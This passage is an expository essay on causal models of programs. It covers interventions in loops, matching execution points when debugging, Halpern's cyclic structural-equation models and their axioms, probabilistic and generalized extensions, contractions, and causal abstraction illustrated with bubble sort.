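In the Turing machine model, every variable keeps its final value forever, but other models use different conventions. The choice affects the result in Icard's example of a simulated race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts at position 1 and the hare at 0. At each step the tortoise moves forward by 1. The hare stays where it is with probability ¾, and otherwise jumps forward by a random whole number from 1 to 7. The loop stops as soon as the hare catches up.

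Let Tₜ and Hₜ be their positions at step t. Icard gives the probability that H₂ ≥ T₂ as about 0.36, or about 0.21 if we set H₁ to 1. The program never changes H₁ after the first pass through the loop, so setting H₁ to 1 at the end of that pass has the same effect here as holding it at 1 for the whole run.

We can check both numbers by hand. Each jump length has probability ¼ × 1/7 = 1/28. If H₁ is 1, the tortoise is at 2 and the loop continues. The tortoise then moves to 3, and the hare needs a jump of at least 2, which has probability 6/28, or about 0.21.

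In an ordinary run, the hare catches up at step 1 if it jumps at least 2, which also has probability 6/28. It can also catch up at step 2, either by staying at 0 and then jumping at least 3 (probability ¾ × 5/28) or by jumping 1 and then at least 2 (probability 1/28 × 6/28). The total probability is 279/784, or about 0.36.

So the figure of 0.36 includes runs that stopped at step 1, before the program assigned H₂ or T₂. They count because Icard's variables start at 0, and 0 ≥ 0 is true. If the loop kept running instead of stopping, a hare that jumped to 2 at step 1 and then stayed there would be behind again at step 2, when the tortoise is at 3. This has probability 1/28 × ¾ = 21/784, and subtracting it leaves 258/784, or about 0.33.

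There are at least four possible conventions:

| After the loop stops | Ordinary run | H₁ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variables not yet assigned stay at 0 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Positions keep their last values | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The race runs on | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Later positions are undefined, so H₂ ≥ T₂ is not true | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The right-hand column is the same throughout, because setting H₁ to 1 guarantees that the loop reaches step 2. But the effect of the intervention depends on the convention. Setting H₁ to 1 makes H₂ ≥ T₂ less likely in the first three rows and more likely in the last. None of these rows is wrong, but the formula H₂ ≥ T₂ doesn't distinguish between whether the hare has caught up by step 2 and whether it catches up at step 2.

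### Which step corresponds to which

Interventions can also make a run longer. Icard considers a race in which the hare jumps 1 at the first step, stays put at the second, and jumps 3 at the third, where it catches the tortoise at position 4. If the hare had not jumped at the first step and its later jumps had stayed the same, it would be only at 3 when the tortoise was at 4. The loop would then go on to a fourth step, which the actual run did not have. The model has no recorded jump to reuse for that step, so it has to draw a new one, and the hare catches up there with probability 3/14.

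It's still easy to compare these two races, because step 3 is the third move in both. In a program with several parts, extra passes through an early loop delay everything that comes after it. Xin, Sumner and Zhang, in *Efficient Program Execution Indexing*, illustrate the problem with a program that reads from a file inside a loop and then reads once more afterwards. In simplified form:

```
1  while condition:
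2      read from the file
3  read from the file
```

Suppose the original run goes through the loop twice, so it reads three times. We then intervene to make the loop condition false the first time it is tested. The new run skips the loop and reads only once. This read comes from line 3, so it should correspond to the last of the original three, but matching the runs by time or by counting reads pairs it with the first.

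Xin and colleagues instead label each event by its place in the nested structure of the run. The first read inside the loop gets the label [1, 2] because it happens at line 2, inside a pass that line 1 started. The second gets [1, 1, 2] because the second pass happens only if the loop continues after the first. The read after the loop gets [3] in both runs, so the labels match correctly.

Choosing labels means choosing the variables of the unrolled model. If we label by time, the model has a variable for "whatever the program reads first", and the intervention changes where that read happens. If we label by nesting, the model has a variable for "the read after the loop", which exists in both runs, and variables for the reads inside the loop, which are undefined in the new run.

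Nesting doesn't always give the match a programmer wants. Xin and colleagues describe a loop that reads one letter per pass and calls a different function for each letter. With the inputs "acb" and "ab", the call for "b" gets different labels in the two runs because it happens in the third pass of one and the second pass of the other. The method instead matches the second passes, which handle "c" in one run and "b" in the other. To fix this, the programmer can mark the point where the program reads a letter and make the letter part of the label. Xin and colleagues accept that no algorithm can find the right correspondence in general, because it depends on what the programmer means by the program. Keeping track of the labels slowed their test programs by 42% on average. *Identifying Execution Points for Dynamic Analyses* (Sumner and Zhang, 2013) reports a more precise method with a 25% slowdown.

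### Tracing a compiler crash

Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, used one-step interventions to debug real software. One version of the GNU C compiler, which translates C code into machine code, crashed on a short piece of C. Zeller first automated a search for the part of the input responsible. The search repeatedly deleted pieces of the C code and reran the compiler. After 21 tests, it had narrowed the cause to the characters "+1.0", without which the compiler worked.

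The next question was how "+1.0" led to the crash. Zeller's tool paused a failing run and a passing run at the same point and listed every difference between their memory contents. It then copied some of the differing values from the failing run into the passing run, let that run continue, and recorded whether it crashed in the same way, finished normally or did something else. By trying smaller and smaller groups of values, it looked for a minimal difference that decided between crashing and finishing. It did this at three points:

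| Point in the run | Differences | Tests needed | Difference that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | Name of the input file |
| Middle | 871 | 44 | An extra "plus" in the compiler's internal version of the code |
| Just before the crash | 1,224 | 15 | A link that made part of that internal version contain itself |

The compiler stores the code it is translating as a tree, and the last difference created a cycle in this tree. A recursive function that traversed the tree then called itself endlessly, like a factorial function without its base case.

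Copying memory contents between runs requires care because a pointer stores the address of other data, and an address from one run may be meaningless in the other. Zeller's tool therefore compares which items point to which and ignores the addresses. Many combinations of copied values were also invalid. The first attempt in the middle of the run copied 436 values at once, and the compiler stopped with a message about inconsistent data. The search treated such results as inconclusive and tried smaller groups. On four other programs, the search also ended with a single difference each time, after at most 42 tests.

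These experiments found causes of the crash but couldn't determine which one was the mistake. Avoiding "+1.0", removing the extra "plus" or breaking the circle would each have prevented the crash. Zeller points out that a person has to judge which values the programmer intended. The "plus" was legitimate and the circle was not, and searching between those two points led to seven lines of code. Those lines rewrote (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c, but used the same stored object for both copies of c. One-step interventions had located the bug, and the next version of the compiler fixed it by changing the rule to make a separate copy of c.

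The method can only find causes that differ between the two runs, so it needs a passing run that closely resembles the failing one. It also has to compare the runs at matching points, so Zeller required both to be at the same instruction, with the same unfinished function calls. To compare them just before the crash, the tool paused both runs at the 95th call of a particular function.

Sumner and Zhang, in *Algorithms for Automatically Computing the Causal Paths of Failures*, criticise this kind of matching as ad hoc and give an example where counting goes wrong. A loop runs twice, and a faulty program calls a function in both passes, while the correct program calls it only in the second. Counting pairs the first call in each run, so it matches a call from the faulty program's first pass with one from the correct program's second pass. The loop counter is 0 at the first of these calls and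 1 at the other, so the method identifies the counter as a cause of the failure, although it is working properly. Matching by nesting avoids this mistake by pairing the two calls made in the second pass.

In a later paper, *Comparative Causality* (2013), Sumner and Zhang describe a problem that remains even with perfect matching. They consider a program that changes y to 5 if y > 1 and z < 6, adds 1 to y otherwise, and then prints y. With y = 1 and z = 3 it prints 2. With y = 2 and z = 6 it prints 3. If we copy only y = 2 into the first run, both conditions hold and the program prints 5, which neither original run did. Zeller's method therefore copies z as well and reports both variables as causes. Sumner and Zhang think it should report only y, because the combined condition is false in both original runs. They found that copying part of the memory created new behaviour of this kind in 11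 of the 15 real bugs they studied.

In a causal model, 5 is the correct answer to what the first run would have printed if y had been 2. Sumner and Zhang instead want to explain why two particular runs differ. Their solution restricts the altered run to branches and dependences that occurred in the original runs, so the alteration is no longer an ordinary intervention.

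## Two equations that depend on each other: Halpern's cyclic models

Unrolling removes a circle of influence by giving every variable a new copy at each step. We can also keep the circle and look for values that satisfy all the equations at once. Take X = Y and Y = −X, where both variables can be −1, 0 or 1. We can't solve these in order, because each equation uses the other's result, but we can try all nine combinations of values. Only X = 0, Y = 0 satisfies both equations.

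This example comes from Halpern's paper on the logic of causal models. Changing the second equation changes the number of solutions:

| Equations | Possible values | Solutions (X, Y) | If we set X to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = Y, Y = −X | −1, 0, 1 | (0, 0) | Y = −1 |
| X = Y, Y = X | 0, 1 | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Y = 1 |
| X = Y, Y = 1 − X | 0, 1 | none | Y = 0 |

The model in the bottom row is the liar sentence again, spread over two variables. No values of X and Y satisfy both equations, but the model still determines what Y would be if X were 1. All three models have exactly one solution once we set either variable. For example, setting X removes the equation X = Y, and the remaining equation then gives Y.

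Halpern sorts models into three nested classes. The narrowest contains the acyclic models, the middle one contains every model that has exactly one solution before and after any intervention, and the widest contains all models. The model X = Y with Y = −X is cyclic but belongs to the middle class, so a cycle doesn't by itself make "what if" questions ambiguous. The other two models in the table belong only to the widest class.

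Circles can also be hard to spot. In another of Halpern's examples, three variables can each be 0, 1 or 2. X₀ is 2 if X₁ is 1, and 0 otherwise. X₁ depends on X₂ in the same way, and X₂ on X₀. The only solution is all zeros. If we set X₁ to 1, X₀ becomes 2, but X₂ stays at 0 because it changes only when X₀ is 1. So no two variables affect each other and no change travels more than one step, yet the influences form a circle, which we would miss if we only checked pairs of variables.

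### True in every solution

When a model has several solutions or none, we need a rule for which statements count as true. Halpern's rule is that a statement holds after an intervention if it holds in every solution of the altered equations. The notation [X ← 1](Y = 0) means "if we set X to 1, then Y = 0 in every solution". Empty brackets, [ ], can stand for no intervention.

Under this rule, every statement is trivially true for X = Y, Y = 1 − X, because the model has no solutions and so none in which the statement fails. For example, [ ](X = 0) and [ ](X = 1) are both true.

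Halpern therefore adds a second operator, written with angle brackets. The formula ⟨X ← 1⟩(Y = 0) means that Y = 0 in at least one solution after we set X to 1. If there are no solutions, every such formula is false. To express that X is definitely 0, we can combine the two operators to say that at least one solution exists and that X = 0 in all of them. In the middle class there is always exactly one solution, so the two operators are equivalent.

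The words "or" and "not" also need more care. In the model X = Y, Y = X, every solution has X = 0 or X = 1, so [ ](X = 0 or X = 1) is true. But [ ](X = 0) is false because of the solution (1, 1), and [ ](X = 1) is false because of (0, 0). We also can't infer [ ](X ≠ 1) from the falsity of [ ](X = 1), since [ ](X ≠ 1) is false because of (1, 1).

None of this happens when the equations have exactly one solution. In that case we can always move "or" and "not" outside the brackets, so the language only needs simple statements like Y = 0 inside them. For the widest class of models, Halpern allows compound statements inside the brackets, so we can say that X and Y are equal in every solution without saying which value they share.

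### Composition and reversibility

Two principles relate the answers to different "what if" questions. Pearl and David Galles introduced both, and Halpern uses them as axioms. In the symbols below, I stands for any background intervention, including none.

- Composition: if [I](W = w) and [I](Y = y), then [I, W ← w](Y = y).
- Reversibility: if [I, W ← w](Y = y) and [I, Y ← y](W = w), then [I](Y = y).

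Composition means that fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. It is one of the conditions in Ibeling and Icard's theorem about programs, and some programs violate it. It holds when the equations have exactly one solution both before and after we replace the equation for W with W = w. If the old solution already has W = w, it also satisfies the new equations, so it must be their only solution.

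Reversibility means that if two values produce each other, they are the actual values. In the model X = Y, Y = −X, setting X to 0 gives Y = 0, and setting Y to 0 gives X = 0, so the solution must be (0, 0). Setting X to 1 gives Y = −1, but setting Y to −1 gives X = −1 instead of 1, so 1 and −1 don't produce each other.

With more variables, the principle still holds for the middle class, because composition ensures that the two interventions give the other variables the same values. If setting W to w gives Y = y, then also setting Y to y changes nothing, and if setting Y to y gives W = w, then neither does also setting W to w. Both interventions therefore give the one solution that exists when W and Y are both set. The first intervention left Y's equation in place and the second left W's, so this solution satisfies all the original equations. In acyclic models, reversibility follows from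 the other axioms, so it adds something only in cyclic models.

When equations can have no solution or more than one, several axioms fail in their original form. The axiom that X has some particular value in every solution is false for X = Y, Y = X. Reversibility also fails for these equations, since setting either variable to 0 makes the other 0, but when neither is set, both can also be 1. For X = Y, Y = 1 − X, even the axiom that X can't have two different values fails, because the equations have no solution and so [ ](X = 0) and [ ](X = 1) are both true.

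Halpern writes that composition holds in arbitrary models, but the equations X = Y and Y = 1 − X are a counterexample. They have no solution when X and Y can only be 0 or 1, so with no intervention, X = 0 and Y = 0 are both trivially true. Composition would then imply that setting X to 0 leaves Y = 0, but Y becomes 1.

Composition holds in all models if we replace "every solution" with "some solution", because a solution with W = w and Y = y remains a solution after we set W to w. Reversibility then holds too, provided the two solutions we compare agree on all the other variables.

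With these changes, Halpern gives a complete list of axioms for the widest class of models, meaning that every statement true in all of those models follows from the axioms. He then adds an axiom that there is always exactly one solution, which gives a complete list for the middle class of models, and another that forbids circles of influence, which gives one for acyclic models. For the simpler language without compound statements, Halpern could not find a complete list for the widest class, and he doubts that one would be of much interest.

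### Interventions that create or destroy solutions

A model can have exactly one solution as it stands and still fall outside the middle class. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example with two real-valued variables:

- x₁ = x₁ + x₁² − x₂ + 1
- x₂ = 1 if x₁ = 0, and x₂ = x₂ + 1 otherwise

The first equation simplifies to x₂ = x₁² + 1. The second can hold only if x₁ is 0, since no number equals itself plus one. The only solution is therefore x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1.

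If we set x₁ to 1, we drop the first equation and the second becomes x₂ = x₂ + 1, which has no solution. If we instead set x₂ to 2, we drop the second equation and the first becomes x₁² = 1, which has two solutions, x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1.

In this example each variable appears in its own equation, which Halpern's definition doesn't allow. But the same problem can arise without that. Another model by Bongers and colleagues, if we leave out its random terms, has three equations:

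- x₁ = x₂
- x₂ = x₁ + x₃
- x₃ = −x₁

The first two equations can both hold only if x₃ = 0, and the third then gives x₁ = x₂ = 0. If we set x₃ to 1, we need x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁ + 1, which is impossible. If we also set x₂ to 1, there is a solution again, with x₁ = 1.

Setting x₃ to 0, the value it already has, lets x₁ and x₂ take any value as long as they are equal. The intervention removes the equation x₃ = −x₁, which had ruled out all the other solutions. So the "every solution" version of composition can fail even in a model that starts with exactly one solution. It can also fail when the variables have finitely many values. In arithmetic modulo 2, where every variable is 0 or 1, setting x₃ to 0 increases the number of solutions from one to two.

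To exclude such cases, Bongers and colleagues require the equations for every subset of the variables to have exactly one solution, whatever values the other variables take. An intervention can't break this condition, because it fixes some variables and the condition already guarantees exactly one solution for the rest. Apart from details about events of probability zero, the models that meet the condition are Halpern's middle class extended to real-valued and random variables. The 2024 paper *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* calls these models "simple".

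For linear equations, the condition is easy to check. Suppose x₁ = a·x₂ + c and x₂ = b·x₁ + d. Substituting the second into the first gives (1 − ab)·x₁ = ad + c, which has exactly one solution unless ab = 1. In the three-variable model above, x₁ and x₂ each depend on the other with coefficient 1, so ab = 1 and the pair fails the condition, although the model as a whole has one solution.

Bongers and colleagues define a model by its equations alone and treat its solutions separately. Their definition therefore includes the badly behaved models, and every intervention produces another model, whether or not the new model has a solution. We can then describe what happened to x₃ above as a sequence of interventions in which a solution disappears and then returns.

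### Spreading probability over the solutions

A different response to multiple solutions is to assign each of them a probability. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, propose a rule for doing so when each variable has finitely many values. One of their examples includes a fair coin u, which is 0 or 1:

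- x₁ = x₂
- x₂ = x₁ XOR u

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. When u = 0, the second equation is x₂ = x₁, and there are two solutions, (0, 0) and (1, 1). When u = 1, the second equation is x₂ = 1 − x₁, and there are no solutions. The equations therefore have one solution on average, although neither value of u gives exactly one.

The probability of a pair of values is the total probability of the coin results for which that pair is a solution, divided by the average number of solutions. The pair (0, 0) is a solution only when u = 0, which has probability ½. The average number of solutions is 1, so (0, 0) has probability ½. The same calculation gives ½ for (1, 1).

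Ferradini and colleagues derive the rule by cutting the circle open, with a method they adapt from quantum teleportation. In this example, we can guess a value for x₂ at random, use the guess to compute x₁, and then compute x₂ from x₁ and the coin. We keep the run only if the computed x₂ matches the guess. The runs we keep are those with u = 0, and half of them have x₁ = x₂ = 0. The final probabilities are the same wherever we cut the circle.

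For acyclic models, we usually find the probability of a set of values by multiplying the probabilities of each variable's value given its inputs. Ferradini and colleagues prove that this works for a cyclic model exactly when the model has one solution on average. The model X = Y, Y = X has two solutions, and multiplying gives each of them probability 1, so we have to divide by 2. The model X = Y, Y = 1 − X has no solutions, so we would have to divide by zero and can't get probabilities this way.

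The rule makes the circle affect things that should be independent of it. In the coin example, every surviving run has u = 0, although the coin was fair. Another of their examples has two independent coins, a and b, with x₁ = x₂ XOR a and x₂ = x₁ XOR b. These equations have solutions only if a = b, so under the rule the two coins always match. This may be reasonable for the time loops in some solutions of general relativity, which are among the intended applications. But it's a poor description of an ordinary program that draws random numbers and then enters a loop, because the loop doesn't affect the numbers drawn before it.

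The rule also gives more probability to coin results that allow more solutions. Suppose we keep x₁ = x₂ but change the second equation so that x₂ = x₁ if u = 0, and x₂ = 0 if u = 1. Now u = 0 allows both (0, 0) and (1, 1), while u = 1 allows only (0, 0). The average number of solutions is 1.5, and the rule gives (0, 0) probability ⅔ and (1, 1) probability ⅓. If we kept the coin fair and divided each result's probability evenly among its solutions, we would get ¾ and ¼ instead. The equations don't determine which method to use.

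### Outcomes without equations

Peters and Halpern go further and drop the equations. In their generalized structural-equations models, the modeller lists the possible outcomes of each intervention, given the values that come from outside the model. An outcome assigns a value to every variable, and the list may contain one outcome, several or none. The only requirement is that if we set X to 1, X is 1 in every outcome on the list.

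Any ordinary causal model can take this form, because we can solve its equations after each intervention and list the solutions. But not every model in this form can be written as equations. In one example, Suzy plays a game with two shells, and shell 1 hides a dollar. She turns over one shell, and then the house turns over the other. She wins the dollar only if she picks shell 1. Both shells end up turned over whichever she picks, so no equation can give her winnings in terms of which shells are turned over. Peters and Halpern can list a different outcome for each choice. They admit that an extra variable for Suzy's choice would make equations possible, but consider it redundant, since the intervention already specifies the choice.

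Leaving out a variable can have a similar effect. Halpern shows that a hidden variable can matter using three variables that are each 0 or 1, with A = B XOR C, B = A XOR C and C = A XOR B. If we set A to 0, the other two equations become B = C and C = B, so B can be 0 or 1. In a model with only A and B, the equation for B would have to give a single value when A is 0, whereas a list of outcomes can include both values.

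The same three variables show why an order of influence is harder to define when there are several outcomes. If we set C to 0, A and B must match, and if we set C to 1, they must differ. But in both cases A can still be 0 or 1, and so can B, so if we looked at one variable at a time, we would conclude that C affects neither. Halpern and Peters therefore define acyclic models by whether changing a later variable affects the earlier ones jointly, and this model fails the test in every order.

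The main gain is for systems with infinitely many variables, especially those that change in continuous time. Such a system needs a variable for every moment, and its equations can't refer to "the moment before", because there isn't one. Peters and Halpern instead take as outcomes all the histories that obey the system's differential equations wherever nobody has intervened. This avoids dividing time into small steps, which would require choosing a step size and checking that it didn't affect the answers.

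They apply this to an electrical circuit in which charge flows back and forth and the capacitor breaks if its charge exceeds 6. Without intervention, the charge starts at 0 and passes 6 just after time 4. Setting the charge to 0 at time 4 only delays the break, because the current is still flowing and the charge later passes 6. Holding the current at 0 between times 3 and 4 prevents the break and keeps the charge close to 4 from then on. Setting the current to 0 at time 4 alone also prevents it, and the charge then swings between about 2.3 and 5.7.

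Because of this freedom, the model no longer comes with a diagram of what depends on what, so methods that rely on such diagrams no longer apply. The lists for different interventions may also be unrelated. Halpern and Peters show which axioms restore which constraints on the lists. The "some solution" version of composition ensures that an outcome with W = w stays on the list when we set W to w. Two other axioms ensure, respectively, that each list has at least one outcome and at most one. Halpern and Peters don't consider it much of a loss that reversibility doesn't carry over. Its general version mentions every variable in the model, which a finite formula can't do when there are infinitely many.

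### Solutions as equilibria

Halpern cites the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who argued in 1960 that there are reasonable ways to interpret equations causally even when they have several solutions or none. On this reading, the variables depend on one another as supply and demand do, or as populations of rabbits and wolves do. A solution is an equilibrium, a state in which the variables no longer change, so the equations have as many solutions as the system has equilibria.

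Suppose a product's price rises with the quantity people want to buy, so that p = q, and that quantity falls as the price rises, so that q = 10 − p. The equilibrium is p = 5, q = 5. If a law fixes the price at 3, it replaces the first equation, and people want to buy 7. This result describes the market after buyers have adjusted and assumes the law stays in force. Interventions in an equilibrium model are therefore naturally held interventions. If someone changed the price once and then let it move freely, we couldn't tell from the equations whether it would return to 5.

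An intervention can also change which equations apply at equilibrium. An earlier framework, causal constraints models, handles this by listing the interventions under which each equation holds. Peters and Halpern prove that these models can represent exactly the same systems as their own lists of outcomes.

Halpern also suggests a connection with unrolled models. We can read X = Y, Y = −X as a timeless summary of a process in which the next value of X is the current value of Y, and the next value of Y is minus the current value of X. If the process settles, we might expect its final values to solve the original equations.

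But the process may not end up at a solution. If this one starts at X = 1, Y = 1, it cycles through four states forever and never reaches (0, 0), the only solution. With X = Y, Y = X, a program that starts at (0, 0) or (1, 1) stays where it started. Both states are solutions, but the equations don't include the starting values, so they don't determine which one a particular run will reach. The probability rule gives each solution probability ½, but a program that starts at (0, 0) returns (0, 0) every time.

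A generalized model could include this information. We could treat the starting values as coming from outside the model and list only the equilibrium that the program reaches from them, or nothing if the program never settles. But to write that list, we would already have to know what the program does when it runs.

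## A loop that settles, and when one equation can stand for it

To know which solution a program reaches, we usually have to run it. We can skip this if a loop ends up in the same place from every starting value, like this one:

```
x := 0
repeat forever:
    x := x / 2 + 3
```

The values of x are 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, closer and closer to 6. As an equation, the last line is x = x/2 + 3, and its only solution is x = 6. One equation therefore gives the limit of an unrolled model with infinitely many variables. (In exact arithmetic, x never quite reaches 6. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, rounding makes it exactly 6 after a little over 50 steps.)

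The three kinds of intervention have different effects on this loop:

| Intervention | Values of x from then on | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One-step: set x to 100 at step 4 | 100, 53, 29.5, 17.75, … | 6 |
| Held: keep x at 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, … | 8 |
| Rule change: x := x/2 + 5 | closer and closer to 10 | 10 |

We model the held intervention by replacing the equation with x = 8, which also changes anything that reads x. If the loop also contains the line `y := x + 1`, y normally tends to 7, but it is 9 when we hold x at 8. We model the rule change by replacing the equation with x = x/2 + 5, whose solution is 10.

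For the one-step intervention, replacing the equation with x = 100 gives the wrong answer, because the program overwrites the 100 at the next step. We have to leave the equation unchanged to get the correct limit, but it still doesn't show how long the disturbance lasts. In the unrolled model, x is about 6.37 at step 12, roughly as far from 6 as it would have been at step 4 without the intervention, so the intervention sets the loop back by eight steps.

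So we can use the single equation to find where x ends up after a held intervention, or after a rule change if the new loop also settles. If we change the rule to x := 2x + 3, the equation has one solution, −3, but x goes 0, 3, 9, 21, 45 and keeps moving away from it.

The form of the equation matters too. The equation x = 6 has the same solution as x = x/2 + 3, but it doesn't contain the 3 that the patch changes to 5. The loop x := 0.9x + 0.6 also tends to 6, but adding 2 to its constant moves the limit to 26 instead of 10. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, make a similar point about continuous-time systems, where different dynamics can lead to the same causal model of the equilibrium.

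### Contractions

Every starting value leads to 6 because each step halves the distance to it. If x is 6 + d, the next value is (6 + d)/2 + 3 = 6 + d/2. After n steps the distance is d/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 for any d.

More generally, a function is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that the distance between any two outputs is at most c times the distance between their inputs. Here c is ½, since (x/2 + 3) − (y/2 + 3) = (x − y)/2. By the contraction mapping theorem, repeatedly applying a contraction to a real number, or to a list of n real numbers, gives results that converge to the same fixed point from every starting value. There can't be two fixed points, because the function would leave the distance between them unchanged instead of shrinking it.

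Having exactly one solution isn't enough. For each of these loops, the only solution of the equation is x = 6:

| Loop | Run from 0 |
|---|---|
| x := x/2 + 3 | 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25, … |
| x := 12 − x | 0, 12, 0, 12, … |
| x := 2x − 6 | 0, −6, −18, −42, … |

Some loops settle without being contractions, but an intervention can stop them from settling. For example, suppose a loop updates two variables together, using their old values, by x := 2x − 4y and y := x − 2y. It reaches (0, 0) within two steps from any start, so (1, 0) goes to (2, 1) and then to (0, 0). If we hold y at 1, the rule for x becomes x := 2x − 4. The equation x = 2x − 4 has the solution x = 4, but a loop that starts at x = 0 goes to −4, −12, −28 and so on.

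Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) prove in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that a contraction still settles when an intervention holds any of its variables fixed. The held variables are equal in any two states we compare, and the rest of the distance between the states shrinks as before.

### Halpern's equations as loops

With the one-step delay that Gladyshev and colleagues use, X = Y and Y = −X cycle through four states from every start except (0, 0). The state (a, b) goes to (b, −a), then to (−a, −b), then to (−b, a), and then back to (a, b). Each step is a quarter turn around (0, 0), which doesn't change the distance from (0, 0), so the loop isn't a contraction. If we looked only at every fourth step, a run from (1, 1) would seem to have settled there, but (1, 1) isn't a solution.

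With X = Y and Y = X, the loop swaps the two values, so it alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) forever unless they start equal.

Updating the variables differently can make a loop with the same equations settle. If the program runs X := Y first and then Y := X, it goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and stays there. For X = Y and Y = −X, we can allow fractions and move each variable only halfway to its new value, with X := (X + Y)/2 and Y := (Y − X)/2. The only solution is still (0, 0), but the loop is now a contraction. From (1, 1) it goes to (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5), and continues to spiral in towards (0, 0).

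Even the version that cycles forever settles when we hold either variable fixed. If we hold X at 1, Y is −1 from the next step onwards, as the equations predict. The equations fail to predict the long-run behaviour only when we leave both variables alone.

Halpern's paper suggests that a process that settles should end at a solution, but immediately contradicts this with the sentence "If Xₜ stabilizes, then there would not be a solution". A "not" seems to be missing, and the intended claim is presumably that there is no solution if Xₜ does not stabilise. That claim is too strong, because the equations X = Y and Y = −X have a solution even though most of their runs never settle.

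A loop that settles does give a solution, because once every variable stops changing, the final values reproduce themselves. Equations with no solution, such as X = Y and Y = 1 − X, therefore give a loop that never settles. All the variables have to stop changing, though. If we add Z = 0 to those two equations, Z is stable from the start, but there is still no solution.

For a loop that approaches a limit without reaching it, the rule also has to be continuous, meaning roughly that it has no sudden jumps. For example, one loop halves x unless x is 0, in which case it sets x to 1. Starting from 1, x becomes ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on towards 0. But 0 isn't a solution, because the rule turns it into 1, and no other number is a solution either.

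### Intervening before or after summarising

Rubenstein and colleagues give a formal test for whether a coarse causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. It uses two translations. The first, τ, turns values of the detailed variables into values of the coarse ones. The second, ω, turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model passes if, for every permitted intervention i,

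τ(solution of the detailed model after i) = solution of the coarse model after ω(i).

In other words, intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening. If the models contain random inputs, both orders must give each result the same probability.

Total cholesterol is an example of a summary that fails, because it is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the disease, so a model that contains only the total can't predict both effects correctly.

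Two conditions also apply to ω. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention. If one detailed intervention includes another and fixes further variables, the same relation must hold between their coarse versions. Without the second condition, a coarse model could represent an untouched system as one that somebody had altered. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ is random, X₂ is −X₁, and the coarse variable is their sum, which is always 0 if nobody intervenes. A coarse model in which the sum is normally random could still match the probabilities, but only if ω mapped "no intervention" to "set the sum to 0".

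### Folding a loop into a cyclic model

For the loop x := x/2 + 3, τ maps a whole run to its limit, and ω maps "hold x at 8 at every step" to "replace the equation with x = 8". This loop passes the test. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that loops with more variables also pass if the rules are linear, the rules together form a contraction, and the constant terms are the same at every step.

We can see a circle of influence appear if we add a second variable. Suppose the loop updates both variables together, using their old values:

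- x := x/2 + y/4 + 3
- y := x/4 + y/2

This loop is a contraction, and it tends to x = 8, y = 4. To get the coarse model, we read each line as an equation and solve it for its own variable, which gives x = y/2 + 6 and y = x/2. The coarse model is cyclic, although the unrolled model is acyclic. If we hold y at 8, the coarse model gives x = 10. In the detailed model, holding y at 8 changes the first line to x := x/2 + 5, which also tends to 10.

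Rubenstein and colleagues use this result to explain what a cyclic model can mean. Its variables can be limits of a process in which every value comes after its causes, even though the variables in a cycle can't all come after their causes.

The constant terms can be random, as long as the program draws them only once, before the loop starts. If a coin toss at that point replaces the 3 in x := x/2 + 3 with 2 or 4, x tends to 4 or 8. If the program tosses the coin again at every step, x never settles. The theorem therefore suits processes that settle quickly compared with changes in their surroundings.

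The theorem also allows only held interventions, and Rubenstein and colleagues warn that a larger set would make the match inexact. Some additions would be harmless for our loop, such as setting x to 100 once, which doesn't change the limit and so could be translated as "no intervention". But if we set x to 8 at every even-numbered step, it alternates between 8 and 7 forever, so there is no limit for the coarse model to represent.

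The theorem as stated has a small gap. Its steps are numbered by all whole numbers, including negative ones, so the process has no first step. The equations for our loop then have infinitely many solutions, xₜ = 6 + c/2ᵗ for any number c, but the paper's definition of a model requires exactly one. All these solutions tend to 6, so the summary is unaffected, and starting at step 0 avoids the problem.

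### A loop that remembers its start

Some loops always settle but have no faithful summary of this kind. Suppose a program repeatedly replaces both x and y with their average, (x + y)/2. From (0, 4) it goes to (2, 2) and stays there. The equations x = (x + y)/2 and y = (x + y)/2 both reduce to x = y, which every pair of equal numbers satisfies, so they don't determine where the loop settles.

No other pair of equations for x and y would do better. If we hold x at any value, y tends to the same value, so the equation for y has to be y = x. By the same argument, the equation for x has to be x = y. But then the model doesn't determine that x and y settle at (2, 2) when we don't intervene.

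The missing fact is that the loop keeps x + y at 4 as long as nobody holds either variable fixed. The causal constraints models mentioned earlier can include this as an equation that applies only when nobody intervenes. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) proves that, under a uniqueness condition, these models can always represent how a dynamical system's equilibria change when variables are held fixed, which ordinary causal models sometimes can't do.

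### Bubble sort

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, extend the test to rule changes and apply the theory to a sorting program. Bubble sort goes through a list from left to right, compares each pair of neighbours, and swaps them if the left one is larger. It repeats this until a pass makes no swaps. For the list 3, 2, 1:

| After pass | List |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1 |
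| 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Their detailed model is acyclic and has infinitely many variables, to allow for lists of any length and any number of passes. They simplify it in three stages. First they remove the variables for individual comparisons and for the number being carried along, which leaves only the list after each pass. Then they merge all the later copies of each position into one variable, whose value is the position's whole history. This makes the model cyclic, because the histories of different positions must together form a valid run. Finally, they replace each history with the value it settles on.

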